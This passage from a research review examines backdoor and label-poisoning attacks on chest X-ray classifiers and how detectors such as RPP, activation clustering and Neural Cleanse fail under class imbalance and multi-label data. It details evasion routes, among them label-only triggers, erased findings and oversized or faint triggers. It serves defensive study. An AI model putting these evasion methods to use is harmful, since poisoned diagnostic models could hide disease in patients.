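The poisoning rate in the last column is always about 0.4%. Contamination of a label depends on the dataset as well as the finding. PadChest has 1,609 images with a hernia, so 500 poisoned images would make up only 24% of that label. Contamination also rises if the developer sets some images aside for testing. *HydraViT* used 86,524 of the ChestX-ray14 images for training. If these included a proportionate share of the hernias, about 175, the poisoned share of the hernia label would rise from 68.8% to 74%.

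When hernia is the target, most of the images with that label are poisoned, so detectors designed to find a poisoned minority can flag the real hernias instead. If k-means separated the 500 poisoned images perfectly from the 227 real hernias, the real hernias would be the smaller group, with 31% of the images, and Tamang's program would flag them and keep the poisoned ones. The spectral method would also flag the real hernias, because the label's average activations would lie closer to the poisoned images, giving them squared scores only about a fifth as high. A defender who followed the rule of removing 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned images would try to remove 750 images from a label that has only 727.

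A radiologist, however, could find this attack quickly. Five randomly chosen images labeled "hernia" would have a 99.7% chance of including at least one poisoned image. The label would also have more than three times its published number of images. A developer can realistically have someone check every image of a very rare finding, which partly makes up for the automatic methods' weakness.

When "no findings" is the target, the poisoned images are a tiny minority and their signal is hard to detect. If ε is the contamination and d is the distance between the average clean and average poisoned activations, the poisoned group adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)d² in the direction that separates the groups. This is 0.20d² at 28% contamination and 0.008d² at 0.8%. The spectral method follows the direction with the most variance. As a rough rule, at 28% contamination the poisoned images therefore stand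 out only if d is at least 2.2 times the clean activations' largest standard deviation in any direction. At 0.8%, d must be at least 11 times as large as that standard deviation. In Hayase and colleagues' one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, the method already failed at 4.8% and 2.4% contamination.

A backdoor attack can work even when poisoned images are a very small part of the dataset. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to a face recognition dataset of about 600,000 and reached a success rate above 90%. But each label in face recognition is one person, so poisoned images probably made up a far larger share of the target label than of the whole dataset, where they were 0.008%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that 50 images could backdoor a label as common as "no findings".

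### Does imbalance make attacks easier?

The most direct evidence comes from *RPP*, in which Lin, Yu and colleagues made datasets imbalanced by removing images. In one version of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they kept every image of one digit and cut the other nine to the same smaller number. The attacker put a trigger on images of the rare digits and relabeled them as the common one, much as someone might relabel a rare disease as "no findings". With 18 poisoned images each time, the attack succeeded more often as the imbalance ratio rose.

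Removing images also shrinks the dataset. At a ratio of 200, only about 6,300 of the 60,000 digits remain, so the same 18 images make up ten times as large a share of the data. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the poisoning rate fixed at 0.3%. The table gives the success rates for triggers of three sizes, where size is the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values.

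| Trigger size | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.6% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 47.9% | 49.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At this rate, the balanced dataset contains about 180 poisoned images and the most imbalanced one only about 19, yet the attack works better on the imbalanced dataset. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network's existing bias toward the common class after training on imbalanced data, which means the trigger doesn't have to change the network's output as much.

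The same bias can inflate the success rate, because the network may label a rare digit as the common one even without a trigger. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) measured this effect in an experiment with vehicle recordings. The training data included only about 182 recordings of trucks, and the attacker relabeled about 26% of these as cars. The classifier then labeled 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the trigger. Similarly, if a chest X-ray classifier already misses most hernias, an attack that hides them will look successful.

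Attackers can also target a rare class. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50. The three attacks that altered labels succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, whether the target class was common or rare. At least one of them used a 10% poisoning rate, which implies that it worked with the rarest class as its target even though more than 85% of that class's images were poisoned.

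The success rates of the two clean-label attacks fell from 87% and 91% for common targets to 34% and 41% for rare ones, although the attacks poisoned half of the target label's images. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of available images. A clean-label attack aimed at hernia in ChestX-ray14 would face the same limit, because it could use at most 227 images.

### What happens to existing detectors?

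On the imbalanced MNIST data, activation clustering found 61.8% of the poisoned images at an imbalance ratio of 2, 57.2% at 10, 31.5% at 100 and 0.1% at 200. Much of this decline probably occurs because the poisoned images make up too small a share of their class to stand out. For example, 18 poisoned images added to a class of about 6,000 make up only 0.3% of it. Lin and colleagues also attribute the decline to k-means, which works poorly when groups differ greatly in size.

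SCALE-UP, another detector, can mistake clean images for poisoned ones when classes are imbalanced. It increases an image's pixel values and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays the same, which tends to happen when the image contains a trigger. But a classifier biased toward a common class also gives consistent predictions for clean images. At an imbalance ratio of 100, SCALE-UP found every poisoned digit but also flagged 84.3% of the clean ones.

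Detectors that examine only the finished model also struggle with imbalance. Pang and colleagues tested two of them, MNTD and K-ARM, on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models trained on imbalanced photograph datasets. The detectors classified between 35% and 56% of the models correctly, no better than guessing. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that a third detector, MM-BD, flags unpoisoned models if their training data were severely imbalanced. The same paper describes training on data with more than twice as many images in one class as in another as impractical. ChestX-ray14 has 266 times as many "no findings" images as hernia images.

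### Judging each image separately

Lin and colleagues designed their own detector, Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), to avoid comparisons between groups of images. A trigger usually still works when someone adds noise to the image, so the classifier's probabilities should change less for a poisoned image than for a clean one. RPP has five steps:

1. Train a preliminary classifier on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor.
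2. Record the classifier's probabilities for an image, add random noise to every pixel, and record them again.
3. Find the class whose probability changed most. Repeat with new noise, and average these largest changes to get the image's score. Lin and colleagues use three noisy copies.
4. Calculate the same score for a clean set of n images and choose the share α of clean images that it is acceptable to flag. The threshold is the clean score at position α(n + 1) from the bottom, rounded up. With n = 100 and α = 0.05, it is the sixth-lowest score.
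5. Flag every training image whose score is at or below the threshold.

As an equation, the score is

s = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + eⱼ)|

where J is the number of noisy copies, eⱼ is the noise in copy j and pₖ is the probability of class k.

Suppose a classifier gives a clean radiograph probabilities of 0.80 for "normal", 0.15 for "pneumonia" and 0.05 for "COVID-19". When noise is added in three separate trials, the probability of "normal" falls to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.35, and no other class changes by more. The largest changes in the three trials are therefore 0.30, 0.15 and 0.45, which give a score of 0.30. A poisoned radiograph starts at 0.98 for "normal" and falls to 0.96, 0.97 and 0.95 with noise, so its score is 0.02. If the threshold is 0.05, RPP flags only the poisoned radiograph.

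The next table compares true-positive rates on CIFAR-10. The first three result columns are for a simple patch, and the last two summarise ten types of trigger.

| Imbalance ratio | Spectral signatures, patch | Activation clustering, patch | RPP, patch | RPP, average of ten attacks | RPP, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 56.1% | 96.7% | 91.2% | 86.7% |
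| 10 | 35.2% | 50.8% | 96.7% | 86.1% | 78.7% |
| 100 | 29.7% | 39.2% | 100.0% | 71.3% | 52.2% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 59.2% | 41.5% |

RPP clearly copes better with imbalance, but the comparison somewhat favours it because it uses 100 trusted images that the two older methods don't need, and Lin and colleagues did not adjust the other detectors for imbalanced data. RPP also gets worse as imbalance grows. This may be because a classifier that strongly favours one class barely reacts to noise even in clean images, so a poisoned image's stability is less unusual. The thresholds are consistent with this explanation. In tests on photographs of house numbers, the threshold was about 0.5 for balanced data and about 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200.

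Rare target classes weaken RPP less than they weaken clustering. When the target was CIFAR-10's rarest class, RPP found between 90.0% and 99.9% of the poisoned images. At an imbalance ratio of 200, that class has about 25 clean images, so even a 0.3% poisoning rate makes roughly 40% to 60% of the class poisoned.

Lin and colleagues tested RPP on single-label images of digits, house numbers, objects, animals and plants, but not on medical images or multi-label data. The test closest to a real dataset used ten naturally imbalanced classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. In that test, RPP found 75% to 87% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 11% to 24% of the clean ones.

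### Attackers who know about RPP

In one test, the attacker used a fainter trigger and raised the poisoning rate to 10% to keep the attack effective. RPP's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.7% with balanced data, 71.0% at an imbalance ratio of 100 and 46.5% at 200. At a ratio of 200, it also flagged 23.0% of the clean images. Removing every flagged image would then reduce the poisoning rate only from 10% to about 7%.

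In another test, a fifth of the images with the trigger also had added noise and kept their correct labels, which made the classifier's response to the trigger less stable. RPP then found 90.0% of the poisoned images in balanced data and 59.7% at an imbalance ratio of 200.

Lin and colleagues also present a mathematical guarantee that RPP will detect any trigger above a certain size. A defender could not calculate this size for an unknown attack, because doing so requires knowing the trigger and the target label. The published proof also seems to establish the reverse, that if an image's score is below a limit, its trigger must have at least a certain size. This does not show that every trigger of that size gives a low score.

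### Why does RPP flag so many clean images?

RPP also guarantees a false-positive rate of at most α + 1/(n + 1), which is 6.0% with α = 0.05 and 100 clean images. In Lin and colleagues' main experiments, the measured rates were up to 23.9% for house numbers, 29.6% for CIFAR-10 and 31.2% for TinyImageNet. Even a 6% rate would mean about 6,700 false alarms in ChestX-ray14.

Chance cannot explain such a large gap. The threshold varies slightly depending on which 100 clean images are used to set it, but by the formulas in the paper's appendix, the false-positive rate should have a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. A rate of 10% would therefore be unlikely, and 30% practically impossible.

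A mismatch between the clean set and the suspect data is a more plausible cause. The guarantee holds only if both come from the same distribution, and Lin and colleagues describe storing a balanced clean set and resampling it to resemble the local data. In the appendix, they tested clean sets with the same imbalance as the training data, and false-positive rates for the patch attack were at most 13.7% on all five datasets. But the improvement is hard to attribute to the clean set, because the rate for this attack on CIFAR-10 reached 29.6% in one experiment and only 14.3% in another with apparently the same settings. A matched clean set also did not help with every attack. RPP still flagged 23.0% of clean images when the trigger was a warp and the imbalance ratio was 100.

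Another appendix test of the guarantee used images that had no part in training the classifier, whereas RPP is meant to inspect images that did. Lin and colleagues set aside 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, used some to set the threshold and measured the false-positive rate on the rest. They repeated this 300 times and report 95th percentiles of 4.0% to 5.5% for clean sets of 100 images, which seems to confirm the guarantee. However, the appendix's own formulas imply a 95th percentile of about 10%, and the reported figures look more like averages.

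This difference suggests another explanation, an inference that Lin and colleagues did not test. A network may partly memorise its training images and give confident, stable answers for them even when noise is added. Clean training images would then score lower than the clean set, and RPP would flag too many of them. The evidence for this is mixed. Memorisation usually increases with longer training, but on balanced data the false-positive rate fell from 9.8% after 20 epochs to 4.5% after 100. At a ratio of 200 it rose slightly, from 14.4% to 15.4%. Applying one threshold to clean training images and to unseen clean images would show whether memorisation is the cause.

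The guarantee also covers only the average over all clean images. Lin and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative clean set may cause more false alarms in some classes than in others. A detector could stay within its overall false-alarm limit and still discard most of the clean images of a rare finding such as hernia.

### Does reweighting rare findings amplify the poison?

Developers often give rare findings extra influence during training, because a network can otherwise reach a low loss while ignoring them. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition to recognise 30 chest X-ray findings including hernia, focuses on this problem. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification* describes two common remedies used in the entry that led the competition's public development ranking.

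One is to show the network images with rare findings more often. The number of repeats for a label is

r = max(1, √(T / f))

where f is the share of images with that label and T is a threshold set by the developer. An image with several labels gets the largest of their values, up to a maximum. Suppose T is 5%. In unpoisoned ChestX-ray14, r is about 5.0 for hernia, so the network sees the 227 real hernias about 1,130 times in each pass through the data. If an attacker relabels 500 other images as hernia, r falls to 2.8. The network then sees poisoned images about 1,390 times per pass and real hernias only about 630 times. If the attacker's target is "no findings", r is 1 and the poisoned images get no extra repeats.

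The team's other remedy is to multiply the loss for each finding by a weight that is higher for rare findings. This weight applies to every image, whether or not it is labeled with the finding, so it does not shift the balance between poisoned and clean images for hernia. It does give errors about hernia more influence on the layers that all findings share.

These effects follow from the formulas, but they may matter little in practice. The closest direct evidence is about a third remedy, logit adjustment, which shifts the raw scores during training according to how common each class is. Pang and colleagues measured five attacks on imbalanced CIFAR-10 with and without logit adjustment.

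| Attack | Common target, without | Common target, with | Rare target, without | Rare target, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger generated for each image | 93.5% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| Warp | 95.1% | 92.2% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Pang and colleagues' own attack | 96.7% | 96.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Clean-label, corner patches | 86.7% | 85.7% | 33.7% | 31.2% |
| Clean-label, wave pattern | 90.8% | 90.5% | 41.4% | 72.8% |

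Logit adjustment made every attack on a common target less successful, though often only slightly. With rare targets, it made three of the five attacks more successful, one of them much more so. Lin and colleagues also found that logit adjustment lowered a patch attack's success rate from 99.7% to 94.3% at a ratio of 200.

The results support the idea that correcting for imbalance can help an attacker whose target is rare and hinder one whose target is common. But they come from single-label photographs, and Pang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all of training, unlike an insider who can only contribute images. To test the effect in radiology, researchers could poison one copy of ChestX-ray14 with hernia as the target and another with "no findings" as the target, then train DenseNet-121 on each copy with and without repeating images of rare findings.

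## How do multi-label annotations change the risk and the detection?

The experiments on class imbalance gave every image a single label. In ChestX-ray14, images with at least one finding have 1.6 findings on average, so an attacker can falsify one label on a radiograph and leave the others correct. Multiple labels also make it less clear which images a detector should compare.

### What an attacker can change

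The labels of a radiograph form a vector of ones and zeros, with one position for each finding. If a dataset covers four findings and a patient has two of them, an effusion and an enlarged heart, the vector has two ones and two zeros.

| | Effusion | Enlarged heart | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one finding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Erase one finding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
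| Erase all findings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the vector | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a backdoor makes the classifier report a false pneumothorax on a radiograph that shows an effusion and an enlarged heart, the patient may get unnecessary tests, but the doctor still learns about the two real findings. If it hides only the effusion, the radiograph still counts as abnormal and someone will probably look at it. Hiding every finding is more dangerous, especially in a hospital that uses the classifier to clear normal radiographs.

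Replacing the label vector makes the classifier report one false disease and miss two real ones. A doctor who checks for the pneumothorax and finds none may dismiss the result as a false alarm, unaware of the two missed diseases. Nwadike and colleagues used this kind of attack, setting the target finding to 1 and all others to 0. Their attack success rate covers only the false disease. To measure the missed ones, a tester would need the miss rate for each of the other findings on triggered images.

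Changing one label may also affect the scores for other findings. *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Srivastava, Gupta and Nath, 2025) describes a classifier for 14 findings that learns how the labels depend on one another. In such a classifier, a false pneumothorax could raise the scores of findings that often accompany pneumothorax, even if the attacker did not change their labels.

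### Why single-label detectors do not transfer directly

Nwadike and colleagues wrote that existing defences assume one class per image and therefore cannot be extended to their attack. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about models that locate several objects in one picture. Nwadike and colleagues' claim seems too strong for chest radiographs, because a defender can treat each finding as a separate yes-or-no problem. In their attack, every poisoned image has exactly one positive label, as in a single-label dataset. Their 40% poisoning rate is a bigger obstacle to defence, because at that rate poisoned images would make up more than two thirds of the positives for any finding in ChestX-ray14.

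Erased labels are harder to detect than added ones. Spectral signatures and activation clustering examine the images that carry the target label, so they don't examine an image whose pneumothorax label has been erased. If an attacker adds the label to 250 images in ChestX-ray14, those images make up 4.5% of all images labeled with pneumothorax. If the attacker instead erases the label from 250 images, they make up only 0.23% of the about 107,000 images without it.

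Detectors that judge each image separately also need changes. RPP adds noise to an image, measures the largest change in any class's probability, and treats a small change as suspicious. Suppose a trigger keeps the pneumothorax score high, so that noise lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.96. If the patient also has a real effusion whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the largest change is 0.30, which looks normal. Measuring each finding separately would avoid this, but a plainly absent finding also has a stable score, near zero. The defender would therefore have to compare the image with trusted images that score high for the same finding, and there may be hardly any for hernia.

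Another common assumption is that the attacker has a single target label. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that most defences focus on single-target attacks and that many do not apply when there are several targets. When each image has a vector of labels, one trigger can add a finding and erase two others.

### Grouping by finding or by combination

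In multi-label data, a defender can cluster all images positive for each finding, which puts an image with several findings in several groups, or cluster the images that share each exact combination of findings. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 radiographs, an attacker adds a trigger and the label "pneumothorax" to 20 images that show an effusion and an enlarged heart.

| Labels | Images before the attack | Images after the attack | Poisoned |
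|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 520 | 0 |
| Effusion | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Enlarged heart | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Effusion, enlarged heart | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Effusion, pneumothorax | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Enlarged heart, pneumothorax | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All three | 4 | 24 | 20 |

When the images are grouped by finding, each of the 20 poisoned images appears in three groups. They make up 6.4% of the 314 images with an effusion, 9.5% of the 210 with an enlarged heart and 16.7% of the 120 with a pneumothorax. The pneumothorax group is the best place to look because the pneumothorax label is the only false one. If k-means separates the poisoned images from the rest of that group, Tamang's program would find them, because it flags clusters that make up as much as 35% of a group.

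K-means splits a group wherever its images differ most, and that difference may be a real disease. Fluid around the lung (an effusion) can cover a large part of a radiograph, so k-means might split the pneumothorax images into 54 with an effusion and 66 without. At 45%, the smaller group is too large to flag, so the program misses the attack. Before the attack, the same split would have given 34 images with an effusion and 66 without, and the program would have flagged the 34 even though they were correctly labeled.

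Tamang suspects that something similar caused the false alarms on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 photographs, where some labels may contain distinct visual subgroups. Chest radiographs probably have more such subgroups. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification* reports strong label co-occurrence in the PadChest images used for the 2026 CXR-LT competition.

Grouping by combination removes this problem, since every image in a group has the same recorded findings. In the example, however, 20 of the 24 images labeled with all three findings are poisoned, so even a perfect split would flag the four real cases, as with hernias. If the attacker had chosen 20 images at random from those without a pneumothorax, about 12 would be in the group with only pneumothorax, 4 in the group with pneumothorax and effusion, and 2 in each of the other two groups, which would have only 8 and 6 images, too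 few for a statistical test.

Each added finding also doubles the number of possible label combinations. There are 16,384 with 14 findings and more than a billion with the 30 findings of the main CXR-LT task. Most never occur, but many of those that do will have only a few images.

Grouping images by finding therefore seems the better starting point, with separate tests for the most common combinations. However, images from patients with several diseases go through several tests, so they are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If each test wrongly flags 5% of clean images and the errors are independent, a clean image with three findings has a 14% chance of being flagged at least once. A developer who deleted every flagged image would lose a disproportionate share of the images from the sickest patients.

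A defender could also estimate how each finding usually changes the activations, subtract those changes, and cluster what remains. In the example, an effusion would then no longer split the pneumothorax group. This would work only if the effects of different findings on the activations are roughly additive, and I know of no test of this method on radiographs.

### A backdoor made only of labels

Multi-label data also allow an attack that changes the labels but not the images. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) used a combination of ordinary objects as the trigger, such as a person, a car and a traffic light. They removed the "traffic light" label from training photographs that contained all three. The trained model recognised traffic lights elsewhere but tended to miss them next to people and cars. Other versions of the attack added a label for an object that was not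 there, or replaced one object's label with another's.

Chen and colleagues tested two types of model on three public collections of everyday photographs, ranging from about 10,000 to 122,000 images. They changed the labels of 5% of the training images in the two smaller collections and 1.5% in the largest. The attacks that erased a label succeeded 85% to 96% of the time. These figures count only photographs that an unpoisoned model labeled correctly. That restriction is sensible because the unpoisoned models already made the mistake the attacker wanted on 9% to 37% of the photographs with the trigger.

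Shorter combinations worked better because longer ones have more partial matches, which weaken the backdoor. For example, a photograph with a person and a traffic light but no car keeps its correct label, so it trains the model to keep predicting traffic lights.

Overall performance hardly changed. Mean average precision fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. This metric measures how well a model ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't, averaged over all objects. But an average over many labels can change little even when performance on one label drops sharply. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, repeated the attack on the two smaller collections. Mean average precision fell by about 2 points, while average precision for the object whose labels had changed fell by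 about 20. In a classifier with 14 findings, a 20-point loss in one finding lowers the average by only 1.4 points. A developer should therefore examine each finding separately, using labels the attacker could not have altered.

This check also has limits. Xu and colleagues designed another label-only attack, triggered by a natural feature unrelated to the labeled objects, such as background colour. The attack succeeded less often on the same collections (68% and 70% of the time), but average precision for the affected object stayed above 93%.

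Activation clustering did not reveal Chen and colleagues' backdoor either. They tested it on an attack that added the label "truck", and the images with this label split into groups of 56% and 44%, a split that would not look suspicious. They do not report how many poisoned images were in each group, so the clustering may have partly separated them. They also used a tool that highlights the pixels behind a model's answer. It highlighted a car as the reason for the false "truck" label, so the error could pass for an ordinary mistake.

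### Could two diseases act as a trigger?

An attacker might remove the "pneumothorax" label from images also labeled "effusion", hoping that the classifier learns to miss a pneumothorax in patients who have both. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have tested the attack on radiographs. The closest evidence that it could work comes from Kulkarni and colleagues' label-only attacks on demographic groups.

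A pair of diseases may be harder to exploit than a pair of objects such as a car and a traffic light. Those objects are distinct, whereas findings on a radiograph overlap and can be faint, and software has already mislabeled some of them. The pair's frequency also matters, because Chen and colleagues' attack became more successful as they poisoned more images. Changing 1.5% of the labels in ChestX-ray14 would take about 1,700 images with the chosen pair, and probably only the most common of the 91 possible pairs occur that often.

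*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that this is not a traditional backdoor, because the attacker has to wait for images that naturally contain the combination. The objection is stronger in radiology, since an attacker can't make a patient develop an effusion on demand. It matters less if the attacker wants to harm many patients instead of a chosen one. For example, an insurer that gains from missed findings could rely on the backdoor to affect whichever patients have both diseases.

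Label-only attacks don't always have this restriction. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and planted a backdoor triggered by a pattern they could later add to any photograph. The backdoor worked 99.4% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 percentage points. The experiment used single-label data and required carefully calculating which labels to change.

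A defender can look for the combination attack by comparing miss rates. If a classifier misses a much larger share of pneumothoraces in patients with an effusion than in patients without one, either the combination is harder to read or the training labels are wrong. An unpoisoned model or a radiologist's review of the labels could help distinguish the two. Comparing miss rates requires trusted images of patients with both diseases, and CheXpert's small public validation set will have few.

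### Checking labels for consistency

Some false labels contradict the image's other labels. CheXpert has a separate "No Finding" category, so an image cannot correctly be positive for both "No Finding" and pneumonia. A program can easily list such contradictions, but an attacker who replaces the whole label vector will leave none.

Other combinations are possible but unusual. In the invented dataset, the number of images with all three findings rose from 4 to 24, which a defender would notice if they had an earlier copy or a similar hospital's data for comparison. But an unusual combination may only mean that a patient is very ill. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) use a related idea to adapt chest X-ray classifiers to new data, giving less weight to images whose predicted findings depart from the usual patterns. Their aim is to reduce noise, and they do not test poison detection. Chen and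 colleagues also chose their false labels to avoid suspicion, adding objects that often appear with the others and erasing the one least related to them.

The radiology reports provide more independent evidence. Rerunning the labeling software on the original reports can reveal findings that were added to or erased from the labels, unless the attacker could also edit the reports.

Where no reports are available, a model trained on both images and text can check whether a label fits the image. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model of this kind, to identify suspicious training images, including those from label-only attacks. A hospital would probably need a version trained on radiographs. It would also have to trust that model, because *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image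 Pretraining* (2025) reports that an attacker can backdoor image-text models by poisoning about 0.01% of their training data.

Confident learning is a general method for finding wrong labels without outside evidence. The developer trains a model on part of the dataset and uses it to score the rest, repeating this until every image has a score from a model that was not trained on it. An image labeled negative is suspicious if it scores as high as typical positives. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) extends the method to several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no classification and giving each image an overall score for label quality.

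Confident learning can miss even accidental labeling errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared it with a review of 40,000 scanned document pages, of which 11.8% had wrong or doubtful labels. With its default settings, the method found less than a quarter of them. Poisoned labels can be even harder to find, because the model learns the backdoor from poisoned images in other parts of the dataset and then predicts the attacker's labels. When Xu and colleagues tried a standard confident-learning program against their label-only attack, the poisoned images received confidence scores at least as high as those of clean images.

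A model trained only on trusted data avoids this problem, but it has to be accurate. Suppose such a model detects 80% of pneumothoraces and correctly clears 80% of images without one. If an attacker adds false pneumothorax labels to 250 images in ChestX-ray14, the model flags 200 of them and about 1,060 of the 5,298 genuine labels, and a radiologist could review all 1,260 images. If the attacker instead erases 250 genuine labels, the model again flags 200 of those images, but it also flags more than 21,000 correct negatives, so fewer than 1% of the flagged images are poisoned. Reviewing the images with the highest pneumothorax scores first would help, though pneumothoraces that the labeling software missed would also be near the top.

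None of these checks finds clean-label poisoning.

### Is there a detector designed for several labels?

No published method for finding poisoned training images appears to have been designed for multi-label classifiers. The closest method, described in *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2024), instead repairs classifiers affected by the attack that uses a combination of objects. It resets some of the suspect model's weights and retrains it, using the original model's outputs as a guide to preserve its accuracy on clean images. The method needs no additional clean images, and Lee and colleagues report that it worked on two standard datasets. However, it does not identify the false labels, so a developer who later trained another model on the same data could reintroduce the backdoor.

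Telltale, a more general detector introduced by Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, might be adaptable to multi-label data because it never groups images by label. It records each training example's loss after every pass through the data and discards the values from early passes, before the model has settled. It then converts the remaining sequence into frequencies and flags examples that differ from the main cluster. In tests on images, audio and text, and on a task that predicts a number instead of a class, Telltale was at least 95.5% accurate at identifying poisoned examples and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones.

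Every radiograph has a loss too, so Telltale could in principle run on ChestX-ray14. But each image's total loss combines the losses for 14 findings, and the attack may leave 13 of them unaffected, which could hide its effect on the other one. Recording a separate loss for each finding might solve this. It would also let the defender examine erased labels, because an image has a loss for a finding whether its label is 1 or 0.

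Object-detection models also give several answers per image, and researchers have built defences for them. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) addresses backdoor detection in incoming images, while ODSCAN searches a trained model for a trigger. Neither is designed to clean a training set, and both concern objects with a definite position, which an enlarged heart or diffuse edema lacks.

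Results from photographs may also be a poor guide to radiographs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) studied adversarial examples, a different threat from backdoors, using three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases. Their conclusions about robustness varied with the dataset, model and measure. They criticised earlier studies for ignoring that diseases occur together and that experts disagree about labels.

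## Can a model obtained from someone else be checked?

A hospital that buys or downloads a classifier seldom gets the training set, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. It can do this using a small, clean set of images that its own radiologists have labeled.

### Reconstructing the trigger

To make a sound classifier call every radiograph "normal", someone would have to change the images a great deal. If a backdoor has "normal" as its target label, a few pixels are enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test based on this difference. It has three steps:

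1. Choose a label and search for the smallest trigger that makes the model give this label to clean images of all other classes. The trigger consists of a mask m and a pattern r, inserted with the same formula that Nwadike and colleagues used.
2. Repeat the search for every label, which gives one candidate trigger per label.
3. Check whether one candidate is much smaller than the others. If so, its label is probably the attacker's target.

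The search in the first step minimises

L + λ|m|

where L is the model's loss when the chosen label counts as correct, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ controls how strongly the search favours small triggers. The program adjusts it so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

The third step uses an anomaly index:

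index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the trigger sizes from their median. An index above 2 counts as suspicious. Suppose a classifier has five labels and the candidate triggers cover 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90, the distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. The index is 70 / (1.48 × 10), or 4.7. If the smallest trigger had covered 75 pixels instead of 20, the index would have been 1.0.

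Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. In the four models with a white square as the trigger, the search found a similar pattern in the same corner. In the other two, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the search found a pattern in a different place and less than a fifth the size of the original. The search finds the smallest pattern that activates a backdoor, which may not be the one the attacker uses.

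The search needs the model's weights, which a vendor may not give. However, *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) mentions a variant that only queries the model. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. On hardware from 2019, a full search of the largest face models, which used 224 × 224 pixel images, took up to 17 days, or about nine minutes for each of their 2,622 labels.

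### Triggers and networks that defeat the search

Because the index depends on size, a large trigger can go undetected. On traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, Neural Cleanse stopped working when the trigger square grew beyond 14 × 14, or 19% of the image. A faint pattern also counts as large if it covers the whole picture. With a mask value of 0.1 everywhere, a pattern on a 224 × 224 radiograph has the same size by this measure as a solid square 71 pixels wide. A warp does not fit the formula because it moves pixels instead of replacing them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, attribute such failures to the assumptions that reconstruction methods make about a trigger's form, and propose a single framework that covers several forms.

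Neural Cleanse can fail on deep networks even when the trigger is small and simple. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, trained four large networks on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, with and without a backdoor. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight combinations of network and dataset, a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two combinations and neither in five. In the deeper networks, the pattern it reconstructed looked more like an object of the target class than the trigger.

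DenseNet-121 has more layers than one of the networks that failed but far fewer parameters than any of them, so these results suggest that it could fail too, but don't show that it will. Qiu and colleagues still considered Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three model checks they examined. ABS, another of the three, stimulates individual neurons to find any that strongly favour one label. It missed backdoors that worked more than 99% of the time when 11% of the training images were poisoned.

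### Why two classes are too few

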